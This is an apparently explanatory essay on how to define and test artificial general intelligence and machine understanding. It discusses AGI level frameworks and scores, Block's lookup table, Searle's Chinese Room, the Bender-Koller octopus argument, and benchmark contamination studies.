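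"Most", "outperform" and "economically valuable" each leave room for argument. Most work could mean most job titles, hours or wages. Morris and colleagues add that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may not have a well-defined economic value. They also worry that a definition based on economic value implies that somebody must deploy the system before it counts, though the charter is ambiguous on this point.

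Profit would be easier to measure, and OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly treated AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. But a product can earn billions without being generally intelligent, as the iPhone did. OpenAI also seems to be moving away from the term. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 are less about a future AGI and more about present concerns.

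### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, rate a system on two scales. Performance is how well it does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level. There are five levels of performance for AI systems:

- **Emerging:** equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better.
- **Competent:** at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
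- **Expert:** at least the 90th percentile.
- **Exceptional:** at least the 99th percentile.
- **Superhuman:** better than every human.

From the competent level upwards, Morris and colleagues compare a model only with people who have the relevant skill, so they compare its written English with that of fluent, literate adults. A "Competent AGI" must reach the competent level on most cognitive tasks, and may do much better on some of them. In September 2023 they classed ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI, because the models were competent at tasks like short essays and simple code but not at most others. They rate DALL-E 2 as Expert because it draws better than most people, although by their own rule they should compare it with people who can draw.

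They think OpenAI's definition fits the Exceptional level best, and that many other definitions of AGI fit Competent. A predicted date for AGI, like one for transformative AI, therefore means little without the definition it uses.

Their first principle is to judge capabilities, not processes. A system could therefore be an AGI without thinking or understanding as people do, and without being conscious. They argue that what a machine can do is much easier to measure than whether it thinks, and matters more for predicting its effects. They also reject definitions that require consciousness, because researchers have no agreed way to detect it. They reject the Turing Test as a measure of AGI because in practice it often shows how easy people are to fool. They allow that better methods for studying the inside of models may one day support measures of process, so the principle could change.

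Konigsberg objects that AI researchers often use correct outputs to support claims about how a system works. For example, a model passes a medical licensing exam, and people report that it "demonstrates medical reasoning". This is a good objection to that report, but Morris and colleagues don't draw the same inference. A model that does a task better than 90% of skilled people has reached the 90th percentile however it works. The objection does apply to the name "Expert AGI". The "I" stands for "intelligence", so readers can easily take the name as the kind of claim about the machine's mind that the definition was written to avoid.

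Some of the required abilities also sound like inner processes. Morris and colleagues want a general system to have "metacognitive" abilities, such as learning new skills, knowing when to ask for help, and modelling what other people think. A tester can still score these from behaviour, for instance by inventing a game, explaining the rules and seeing how well the system plays.

The harder problem is that Morris and colleagues don't provide a test. They leave open which tasks count, what share of them a system must do and whether any are compulsory. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. It is easier to show that a system has not reached a level, because testers only need to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Morris and colleagues want testers to show that a system has reached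 a level by adding new tasks until any remaining failures are too unusual to matter. Evaluators could easily disagree about when that point has come.

### A score based on human psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, it takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological theory that divides human intelligence into broad abilities and many narrower ones. Psychologists derived the theory mainly by factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which people's scores tend to rise and fall together.

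Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the theory into ten domains, each worth 10% of an "AGI Score". A score of 100% means AGI.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say whether a sandwich takes longer to make than bread | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4% | 10% |
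| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address the user gave earlier in the day | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotation | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0% | 6% |
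| Speed | Name the colour of an image as fast as possible | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Different graders may give the same model different percentages, because the definition specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions and anyone can grade a model by hand. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, but accept that other weights could be reasonable.

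*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises the averaging because it lets strengths in some domains make up for weaknesses in others. Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would give GPT-5 a total of zero, because it scored zero for long-term memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a model with 90% overall and no such memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile. Averaging can make a system look closer to AGI than it is, but it can't make one count as AGI by mistake, since that takes full marks in every domain.

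The scores are also old. In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Todd expects GPT-5.4, a later model, would do better in a good harness, especially on memory, but he doubts it would reach 100% and gives no score. The 57% score is for one model from 2025, so it is weak evidence of how well the best systems perform now.

### Does the psychological definition bring cognition back in?

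Hendrycks and colleagues say they test for "underlying" abilities because a system might do a general task by using a strength to cover for a weakness, which they call a "capability contortion". One example is putting a whole project's documents into the model's context, the text it can work with at once, to make up for its inability to store new memories. Another is giving it a search engine because it can't reliably recall facts. Hendrycks and colleagues treat these workarounds as hiding a defect, whereas under Morris and colleagues' principle, a workaround that produces good enough results is just a way of doing the task.

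Part of their case against workarounds is about performance. They say long contexts take a lot of computation and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated information. A tester could check the second claim by setting longer tasks. If a system with long contexts or saved notes eventually did those tasks as well as a person with a good memory, only the claim about underlying abilities would remain. A test scored on outputs could not easily settle that claim, and every item in their battery is scored on outputs. The definition therefore uses behavioural evidence to support a claim about how abilities are organised, although it makes no claim about consciousness.

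That claim needs construct validity, meaning that the tests must measure in a machine what they measure in people. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, warns that designers of human tests assume that test-takers have the basic features of human intelligence. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says that a machine with a given score may not be able to do what a person with that score could. The same problem applies to factor analysis, which groups abilities by how scores vary among people, because scores may not vary in the same way among machines. A person who can recall an address after an hour can usually recall a story as well, but an engineer could build a system that stores only addresses.

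A high score wouldn't necessarily mean a system could replace workers, either. Hendrycks and colleagues say their measure does not directly predict automation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, praises their definition for specifying the human comparison group precisely, but finds it unclear whether a system that performs only when prompted would qualify. OpenAI's definition, by contrast, requires a high degree of autonomy. Conversely, a system that outperformed people at most paid work but couldn't keep a musical beat would not be an AGI under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition.

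Google DeepMind has since combined psychological categories with its rule about capabilities. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) list ten faculties, including attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, but score only what a system accomplishes. They say earlier efforts, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, don't cover the whole of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Their protocol gives people and AI systems the same unpublished tasks under the same conditions, then reports what percentage of the people each system outperforms. The people would be a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, which is a lower standard than the skilled adults in *Levels of AGI*. Since most of these adults can't program, a system could easily outperform half of them at programming.

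Burnell and colleagues also recommend testing the whole system with its built-in tools, so a model that keeps notes would get credit for remembering. They admit that this is a bit like calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator. So far they have published only hypothetical profiles, and have found large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

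The categories rest on a hypothesis that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties will probably fail at some real tasks that most people can do. Researchers could test this by measuring the faculties of many systems and checking whether the resulting profiles predict which tasks each system fails. If they did, forecasters would have a reason to use the profiles even if nobody knew whether "attention" in a machine resembled attention in a person.

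## Could a machine pass every test and still understand nothing?

Expert judges, longer conversations and less familiar tasks could improve most of the tests described so far. Some philosophers think that a machine could pass even perfect tests without understanding anything. They argue from imaginary cases: a machine that looks up its replies in a huge table, a man who answers questions in Chinese by following instructions, and an octopus that taps into a telegraph cable.

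Showing that a machine could pass behavioural tests without understanding is much easier than showing that a real machine that passes them probably doesn't understand. A definition of intelligence has to hold in every possible case, but someone judging a real machine only needs to know what is likely.

### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block starts by improving the view he wants to refute, that intelligence is a disposition to pass the Turing Test. On that view, whether something is intelligent would depend on how gullible the judges were. Block therefore drops the judges and assumes, for the sake of argument, that a "sensible" reply can be defined without mentioning the mind. He also replaces the disposition with a capacity, because someone who is paralysed or pretending to be stupid can be intelligent without being disposed to reply sensibly. Intelligence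 then becomes the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. By "intelligence" Block means having thought or reason at all, rather than being cleverer than other people.

Block then describes a machine that fits the definition. A person could type only finitely many strings of sentences in an hour. A very large team of programmers records every string that reads as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps as his imaginary Aunt Bertha would. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine randomly picks a recorded string that begins with it and types the next sentence in that string. After the interrogator's next remark, it does the same with the strings that begin with all three sentences so far, and it continues this way for the hour.

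Block's argument runs as follows:

1. If intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any remarks, then anything with that capacity is intelligent.
2. The table machine has that capacity, at least for an hour.
3. The table machine is not intelligent.
4. So intelligence is not that capacity, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process behind it.

Most of the dispute is about whether the machine lacks intelligence. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because if it makes a clever pun, a programmer already thought of that pun for that very conversation. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Spectators may think he is a genius until they learn his method. Block thinks the machine would be no more intelligent if the same tapes had come into existence by a cosmic accident and it were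 repeating nobody's ideas, because all it does is search for a match.

The machine also lacks functional understanding, since nothing inside it connects one use of a concept with another. If someone edited a single string so that the machine said Madrid was in Peru, it would still say Madrid was in Spain in every other conversation.

A behaviourist can still insist that the machine is intelligent. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, compares having a cold with being fluent in Italian. A child can fake a cold, because having one means having the germ as well as the cough. But it would be silly to say that a man who has chatted in perfect Italian for an hour is only faking his fluency. People who accept the Turing Test think intelligence is like fluency, while people who reject it think it is like a cold. The comparison may still help Block,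 because even fluency seems to require something behind the performance. A man who had memorised a reply to every possible Italian remark, without knowing what any of them meant, would not be fluent in the ordinary sense.

Block also denies that he is prejudiced against minds unlike ours. He would still call Martians intelligent if they turned out to think by quite different methods, because he rules out one kind of process without requiring any particular kind.

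The argument also applies beyond typed conversation. A robot with cameras of limited resolution could receive only finitely many sequences of images in a given time, and the same would be true of its other senses. Programmers could in principle store a suitable movement for every sequence, so such a machine could also pass Harnad's Total Turing Test.

### The size of the table

Suppose a conversation is 1,000 characters long, less than a page, and each character is one of 30 symbols. There are then 30^1000 possible strings, or about 10^1477, compared with about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

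Most of those strings are gibberish, and the programmers could leave them out. A common estimate is that each character of ordinary English carries about one bit of information, which leaves roughly 2^1000 plausible strings, or 10^301. If the machine stored only one reply to each remark, only the interrogator's half of the conversation would branch. There would then be about 2^500 strings, or 10^150, which is still far more than the number of atoms. Block estimates 10^1500 strings for his hour-long test.

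Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. He is right, because behaviourists offered their view as an account of the concept of intelligence, and one possible counterexample is enough to refute such an account. In the same way, a lawyer can show that a definition of murder is too broad by inventing a killing that fits the definition but isn't murder.

As Copeland points out, Block's lookup table counts only against defining intelligence as passing the test. The table would need more atoms than the universe contains, so it can't be how a real program produced its answers. Block's argument therefore doesn't weaken the inference that a real machine that passes is probably intelligent.

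Block also tries to make his machine more realistic. He suggests that matter in some part of the universe might be infinitely divisible, so that the tapes would fit into something the size of a head. Shieber rejects this, arguing that current physics limits the information a region can hold, however finely its matter divides. Block's more practical suggestion is a hybrid that combines a fairly small table with tricks like ELIZA's. Real people get bored, misread questions and ramble, so a machine that only has to do as well as they do could make many similar mistakes and still pass.

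### Shieber's defence of the test

Shieber grants that Block's machine is logically possible, and therefore that passing the test does not logically guarantee intelligence. But he argues that passing can be extremely strong evidence that a machine can converse in general and does not rely on a table.

Shieber begins with the general ability. Suppose a machine has it if it can reply sensibly to at least half of all possible series of remarks. A tester picks *k* of these series at random, and the machine replies sensibly to more than three-quarters of them. The probability that a machine without the general ability would do this well is below e^(-*k*/16), which is about one in 500 for 100 series and one in 10^27 for 1,000. Shieber takes the idea from interactive proofs in computer science, in which one party convinces another of a claim by answering random challenges, and the chance that a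 false claim passes by luck shrinks with every round.

To rule out a table, he estimates how much information the universe could store. He allows one bit in each cube whose side is the Planck length, about 10^-35 metres, below which physicists think storing anything would create a black hole. This gives less than 10^184 bits, which he generously raises to 10^200. The storage a table needs doubles with each extra bit of conversation, so even a table as large as the universe would run out after about 670 characters, or less than a minute of talk. If the universe could hold 10^1200 bits instead, a conversation of about 800 words would be enough to rule out a table.

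Shieber adds in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) that a memorizing machine must fetch its replies in time, so distant storage is useless because no signal travels faster than light. With this limit, the longest test such a machine could pass lasts about 27 seconds. For a store one mile in radius with a more realistic density, the limit is 5.6 seconds. A thousand times more storage would add only about 0.6 seconds.

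The same arithmetic shows that current language models are not lookup tables of Block's kind. Llama 3.1 405B, which passed in Jones and Bergen's study, consists of about 405 billion numbers, which take up roughly 6.5 trillion bits at 16 bits each. A table of that size could only cover conversations of up to about 43 characters, or nine words. Llama may well have memorised some passages from its training data, but it can't have memorised a reply to everything the interrogators might have typed.

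Shieber claims only to have answered Block's argument, and says that some other argument against the test might succeed. His reasoning also requires the questions to be a random sample of everything that could be asked, or at least to be no easier to prepare for than such a sample. But interrogators in San Diego mostly made small talk. If a machine's designers know what judges tend to ask, they can prepare it for those questions, and it may pass without the general ability. Shieber warns about the "cooked demo", where the questioner keeps to subjects the program handles well and an onlooker can't tell. A machine like Block's hybrid is therefore a more realistic worry than the full table, and a tester can guard against it by asking unpredictable questions.

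### Why a compact program can't be a table

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) focuses on how the resources a program needs grow with the length of the conversation. A lookup table of whole conversations grows exponentially, so doubling the length squares the table's size. If a program's needs grew with the square of the length, doubling the length would only quadruple them. A program that can keep up sensible conversation as the length increases, with its needs growing at roughly that slower rate, is not looking up whole conversations and must build its replies from reusable parts.

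A sceptic could answer that no such program exists, and that any machine able to pass would have to be about as inefficient as the table. Aaronson states this claim explicitly, and it is far stronger than Block's claim that a table is possible. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) points out that nobody can prove with current mathematics that a table is essentially the best way to simulate a brain. The claim looks unlikely because the human brain can hold a conversation while taking up very little space, though a sceptic could still deny that any program can do what a brain does.

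At a conference in 1978, Daniel Dennett suggested taking account of this by defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly without the exponential explosion. Block answers that Dennett has conceded the main point, because the new condition is about the machine's inner workings. That is a fair answer to a behaviourist. But if a test can show that a machine meets the condition, as Shieber argues, then behaviour can be evidence of the inner workings that matter.

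Block therefore also needs a compact machine that passes without being intelligent. He imagines a computer that calculates the path of every particle in someone's body and makes a robot move accordingly. He thinks it arguably only calculates what a thinking person would do, without thinking itself. He is much more tentative about this example than about the table. He made a similar suggestion about a machine that simulates a person's psychology, but Shieber reports that in 2002 Block said that suggestion went too far.

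### The Chinese Room

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, John Searle (1980) makes a broader claim than Block. He argues that no machine understands anything merely because it runs the right program, however sophisticated.

He was criticising research on programs that answered questions about short stories. Given a story in which a customer storms out of a restaurant after getting a burnt hamburger, such a program can answer that he didn't eat it, although the story doesn't include this detail. Some researchers said these programs literally understood the stories.

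Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in a story and some questions, all in Chinese. The rulebook tells him which characters to pass back, and he recognises them only by their shapes. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's. He also answers questions in English, which he understands. To the people outside, his answers in both languages are equally good, but he doesn't know what the Chinese ones mean or even that they are answers.

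Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so if following the rules doesn't make him understand Chinese, running them doesn't make the computer understand it either. Unlike Block's table, the rulebook can be compact and the processing can be as complex as anyone likes, so Shieber's calculations don't rule the room out.

**The systems reply** is that the whole system, including the rulebook and Searle's notes, understands Chinese, even though Searle doesn't. He is only one part of it, like a processor in a computer. Searle answers that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

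Memorising the rules doesn't settle the matter, because something inside a person might have a property that the person lacks. If Searle were asked in English whether he understood Chinese, he would say no, but if the question were put in Chinese, the answer would be yes. A defender can say that the Chinese answers belong to a second system that shares his brain. Searle replies that the only reason to believe in this system is that it passes the test, and the two sides disagree about whether passing is enough. He is right that the defender can't assume it is, but he can't assume the opposite either, and he needs more evidence than his own failure to understand Chinese.

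The scale of the task also makes the intuition less trustworthy. Llama 3.1 405B performs roughly 800 billion arithmetic steps to produce one word or part of a word. A man doing one step a second without sleeping would need about 25,000 years. This doesn't show that the room would understand, but people may be confident that it wouldn't because they picture something much simpler than a program that could hold a conversation, such as someone shuffling cards for an afternoon.

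**The robot reply** is that the room lacks understanding because it has no contact with the world. If engineers put the program in a robot with cameras and arms, its symbol for "hamburger" could be connected to actual hamburgers. Searle correctly points out that this gives up the claim that running a program is enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the characters now come from a camera and others move the arms, but he doesn't know that, and he still understands nothing. This second answer works only if the systems reply fails, because Searle is again looking for understanding in the man rather than in the robot.

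**The brain-simulator reply** supposes that the program copies the firing of every neuron in the brain of a native Chinese speaker. Searle responds by imagining a man who opens and closes valves in a network of water pipes, where each connection corresponds to a synapse. He says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He compares the brain simulation to a computer simulation of a rainstorm, which doesn't get anybody wet, and argues that copying only the pattern of firing leaves out whatever power brains have to produce understanding.

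But some simulations are examples of what they simulate. A computer that simulates someone adding two numbers also adds them. So the question is whether understanding is more like rain or addition. Functionalists, who define mental states by their causal roles, think it is like addition. Searle thinks it depends on the brain's causal powers, but he doesn't identify which ones matter, so it is hard to check whether a computer lacks them.

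Inspecting a system's parts doesn't help much. The philosopher William Lycan suggested imagining being shrunk to the size of a molecule inside a living brain. One would see only molecules bouncing about, and it might seem absurd that they could amount to anybody's experience. Block accepts that such stories change people's intuitions, and concludes that intuitions about these cases need other support. He also rejects Searle's general claim, because he thinks some systems in which a person manipulates symbols would be intelligent, provided the systems' inner states were related to one another as ours are.

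The Chinese Room also doesn't rule out functional understanding. If the rulebook handles new stories correctly because its rules capture how the concepts are related, the room has functional understanding as defined here. Searle would say that this isn't real understanding, because the symbols still don't mean anything to the system. Someone who only wants to know whether a machine will use a concept correctly next time can accept his conclusion, because it doesn't affect the answer.

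### The octopus on the telegraph cable

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller use a thought experiment to examine what a system can learn from text. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it becomes extremely good at predicting how each person will reply. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of them itself.

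For a while nobody notices, because small talk is predictable. Then the islander invents a coconut catapult and sends instructions for building one. The octopus can reply that it is a lovely idea, because people often say that about ideas, but it can't build the catapult or say how well it works. Finally, a bear attacks and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, but the octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

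Bender and Koller define form as the marks and sounds of language, and meaning as the relation between form and what speakers want to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. They conclude that a system with access only to form can't learn meaning, though it might learn some if it also had other data, such as pictures.

Unlike Block's machine and Searle's room, which never fail a test, Bender and Koller's octopus does fail, so part of the octopus argument is a prediction that researchers can check. Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and its replies were useless. A current chatbot will readily suggest what to do with the sticks. This counts against any prediction that models trained largely on text can't give such advice, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because people have written so much about bears. The odd puzzles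 that Claude Opus 4.5 failed in Hume's trials were a better test of such predictions, since the model had seen far less like them.

One reply is that a word's meaning depends at least partly on its inferential role, that is, on which statements follow from which. People learn words like "bankrupt", "postpone" and "prime number" largely by learning what follows from them, and text is full of such connections. An octopus that had worked out that bears are animals, that animals avoid pain and that sharpened sticks cause pain would know something about bears, and could even give good advice about them.

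An opponent can object that the symbols are still connected only to other symbols. *Going Whole Hog* (Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, 2025) quotes two other philosophers' phrase for this, a "representational merry-go-round". Knowing every connection among words wouldn't tell you which things in the world they refer to. Inferential role therefore seems to explain the meaning of number words and legal terms well, but the meaning of a word like "bear" less completely.

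Cappelen and Dever give a different reply, based on externalism, a tradition in the philosophy of language. On this view, what a word refers to depends on the speaker's connections to the world and to other speakers, not only on what is in the speaker's head. Someone who has never been to Paris can talk about Paris, because other people have been there and passed the name on. Cappelen and Dever argue that a language model is connected to the world in the same way, because its training text came from people talking about real things, and being told about something is a way of encountering facts about it.

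This is a strong reply to the claim that a model's words can't be about anything. It does less to show that the model understands those words, since a person can pick up a name and use it to refer to something while knowing almost nothing about it. Some externalists also require speakers to intend to use a name as earlier speakers did, which brings back the question of whether the model has intentions.

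Training may provide further connections between words and the world. Developers now train models on images as well as text, and reward them for writing code that runs correctly. When the code fails, the correction depends on what happened when it ran, not just on what people usually write next. So the octopus argument applies less directly to today's models than to a system trained only on text.

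Words can also have a meaning without the speaker meaning anything by them. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) discusses a doctor who accidentally says something other than what they meant. The doctor's words still have their usual English meaning. Similarly, a chatbot's sentence about Paris could be meaningful and true even if the chatbot had nothing in mind.

### When behaviour is enough, or nearly enough

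Dennett thought that philosophers expect too much of belief and understanding. People predict one another's behaviour by assuming that others have beliefs and goals and will act sensibly on them, an approach he called the intentional stance. It also works for a chess computer, whose moves are much easier to predict by assuming that it wants to win than by studying its circuits. Dennett held that a system whose behaviour people can predict well this way across many situations really does have beliefs, and that there is no further fact about whether those beliefs are genuine.

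This doesn't make every useful description true. Someone could say that a thermostat wants the room to be warm, but that helps us predict little that we couldn't predict from its simple mechanism. Dennett thought that treating people as having beliefs identifies real patterns that an observer would miss by following only their atoms.

Block's machine is a difficult case for this view, because one could predict its replies very well for an hour by treating it as Aunt Bertha. Dennett could say that such a machine can't exist, or exclude it with his condition about exponential explosion. With that condition, behaviour alone is not quite enough. Still, Shieber quotes Dennett's 1985 verdict that the unrestricted Turing Test is "plenty strong enough as a test of thinking".

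Cappelen and Dever go further and claim that existing language models are full linguistic and cognitive agents, with minds much like ours in many ways and perhaps very unlike ours in others. They start from everyday observations, for example that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France and answers it. They then argue that mental states come in networks, so something that answers questions normally knows things, something that knows things has beliefs, and something that acts has intentions and goals.

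They insist that this is not functionalism, because they claim only that behaviour is strong evidence of understanding, not that understanding consists in the right behaviour or causal role. Someone who finds Jones standing over a corpse with a knife can reasonably conclude that Jones is the murderer, although he might not be. In the same way, they say, Block's table, Searle's room and the octopus show at most that the evidence could mislead, which everybody already knew. A sceptic has to name a feature that understanding requires and then show that language models lack it.

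This is a good answer to anyone who treats a possible counterexample as a likely one. But the comparison with Jones depends on knowing roughly how often someone found with a knife and a corpse turns out to be innocent, and nobody has a comparable record for machines that answer questions well. Moreover, developers train language models to produce text like that of people who understand their subject, so we should expect some sensible answers whether or not the models understand.

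Cappelen and Dever also rely on the claim that people are excellent at detecting mental states. People are good at detecting them in other people, but their record with machines is worse. Block recalls that when Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary used his program ELIZA, she asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. ELIZA rarely fools anyone who sets out to test it, which is a reason to trust careful testing more than first impressions.

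Cappelen and Dever are more convincing about failures. People sometimes remember events that never happened, and they still have minds. A language model that invents a reference or makes a silly mistake in reasoning may have one too. Cappelen and Dever imagine aliens with perfect memories who decide that humans are mindless because they can't recall what they did 742 days ago. An odd failure can show that a model lacks a particular ability, but not that it understands nothing.

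### "Must" and "probably"

Block's argument is about whether a machine that passes every behavioural test must be intelligent, and it has almost no bearing on whether such a machine probably is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the suitably modest view that if a program repeatedly holds up under demanding interrogation, we have at least a prima facie reason to think it intelligent.

Passing a test is stronger evidence of understanding when machines without understanding would rarely pass it. Suppose the odds that a system has functional understanding are even before the test. If systems with it pass 90% of the time and systems without it pass 45% of the time, a pass raises the odds only to two to one. If the tester uses new cases that systems with it still pass 90% of the time but systems without it pass only 1% of the time, a pass raises the odds to 90 to one. These invented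 numbers show why the choice of questions matters so much. Shieber's and Aaronson's arguments strengthen the inference from passing to understanding by excluding one way of passing without it. The octopus argument weakens the inference for familiar questions, which a system that has seen enough text could answer by prediction alone. It has much less force for cases unlike anything in the training data.

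Searle's argument works differently. If no program could ever produce understanding, the chance that a machine understands because of its program is zero, however well it does on the test. Shieber similarly says that evidence won't move people who believe they have already proved that machines can't think. So the Chinese Room affects whether a machine that passes probably understands, but only to the extent that someone accepts Searle's premise about programs, and the replies to the argument give good reason not to be certain of that premise. Someone who gives the premise a 30% chance of being true should be at most about 70% confident that a machine has that kind of understanding, unless something besides its program could produce it.

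No such limit applies to functional understanding, because Searle's argument doesn't deny that a program could have it. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) argue that the dispute over whether models have human-like capacities or only match patterns stems from deeper disagreements about language and cognition. Experiments might never settle some of those disagreements. But whether a model has functional understanding is partly an empirical question, and both harder tests and studies of the model's internals can provide evidence. The philosopher David Chalmers sets Block's and Searle's objections aside when the aim is to predict what machines will do, because a machine's effects depend on its behaviour.

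## Does a high score show a general ability?

Passing a test is better evidence of ability when the questions are new and difficult, but only if the test has construct validity, meaning that it measures the ability people take it to measure. A test can lack construct validity even when every question is fair and the marking is perfect.

Suppose a test contains 1,000 physics problems, 800 of which were in the training data of two AI systems. System A solves 90% of both the familiar and the unfamiliar problems. System B solves all of the familiar problems and half of the unfamiliar ones, so both systems score 90%. An engineering firm then gives them work in which only 10% of the problems are familiar. If these rates hold, System A will solve 90% of the firm's problems and System B will solve 55%.

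| | Familiar items solved (of 800) | New items solved (of 200) | Test score | Problems solved at the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 720 | 180 | 90% | 90% |
| System B | 800 | 100 | 90% | 55% |

At the firm, where a tenth of the problems are familiar, B solves all of those and half of the rest, or 55% in total. The test score of 90% was a good measure of A's general ability at physics problems but a misleading measure of B's. It would still have predicted B's results correctly in a job where 80% of the problems were familiar, as they were on the test.

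A tester who knew which problems were in the training data could score those problems separately from the rest. Outsiders rarely know this, so writing new problems is easier. Twenty new problems would almost always be enough to tell systems A and B apart, since A should solve about 18 and B about 10.

### How much of a score is memory?

The questions and answers of many well-known benchmarks are on the web, where developers collect training text. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, a set of thousands of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They counted a question as contaminated if the search results contained its correct answer word for word and more than 30% of its eight-word sequences. By this rule, 13.8% of the questions were contaminated. The true figure may be higher, because a search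 finds only some of the copies, but a copy on the web doesn't show that any model has memorised the question.

To test for memorisation, researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 100 questions from six subjects in two ways. One version used different words, and the other described each question's main subject instead of naming it. A model that knows the material should do about as well on all three versions. Six models averaged 61.5% accuracy on the original questions, 56.4% on the reworded ones and 54.5% on the indirect ones.

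Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 each scored 14.6 points lower on the indirect questions than on the original ones. GPT-4o's score did not drop, perhaps partly because it had written the indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 got only 29% of the original questions right, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the researchers may have misread its answers. Excluding that model would raise the average drop from 7 points to 7.7.

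Reddy M and Karmakar are too strict in writing that a model relying purely on reasoning would lose no points when questions are asked indirectly. An indirect question takes an extra step to understand, and people would probably lose a few points as well. The experiments also agree less than Reddy M and Karmakar think about which subjects are most contaminated. The web search flagged science and technology most often, but scores fell by about 9 points on average in the three science and technology subjects and by almost 20 in law and ethics.

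In its last experiment, the study hid either a wrong answer option or a word of the question and asked the models to fill it in. The average model did this well enough to suggest memory on 72.5% of the questions. But developers train language models to guess missing words from context, and a model can often do so in a sentence it has never seen. The study compares the models' guesses with random word choices, so ordinary good guessing looks like memory.

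The seven-point drop is the most useful of these numbers. System B would lose 50 points on new problems, so the average model here is much more like A than B, at least in how much it depends on exact wording. Rewording can't show whether a model remembers a problem's solution, as opposed to its text. This limitation matters for physics problems but hardly matters for history questions, which test whether the model remembers a fact.

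### Skill and intelligence

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that even a general skill like system A's is different from intelligence. ARC Prize, the foundation he co-founded, says that developers with unlimited training data can "buy" skill for a system. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills across a range of tasks. That efficiency depends on what the system knew at the start, how much experience it needed, and how far the new tasks differ from that experience.

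If two students both score 90% in a physics exam, one after studying ten worked examples and the other after ten thousand, they are equally skilled. By Chollet's definition, the first is more intelligent, provided that both started with the same knowledge.

A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about this definition, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence in the broad everyday sense is just efficient learning. The doubt is reasonable, since an elderly physicist may learn slowly and still solve problems that defeat her quicker students, and few people would call her less intelligent. Forecasters can use skill to judge what a system can do now, and learning efficiency to help estimate how soon and how cheaply it could do something else.

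Chollet's test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consisted of coloured grid puzzles. Each puzzle gave a few examples of a hidden rule, which the test-taker had to work out and apply to a new grid. Every puzzle was different, so that nobody could pass by remembering answers. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the latest version, explains how developers can get round this. They can have a model invent and solve millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train it on the reasoning that worked. A puzzle in the real test may then be new to the model even though its training data contains thousands of similar ones.

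The foundation believes that something like this happened, deliberately or not, to ARC-AGI-1 and its successor. Its evidence is suggestive. When Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received grids of numbers, it wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, as they are in ARC puzzles, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. So the split between familiar and new items in the physics example is too simple, because new items vary in how closely they resemble old ones.

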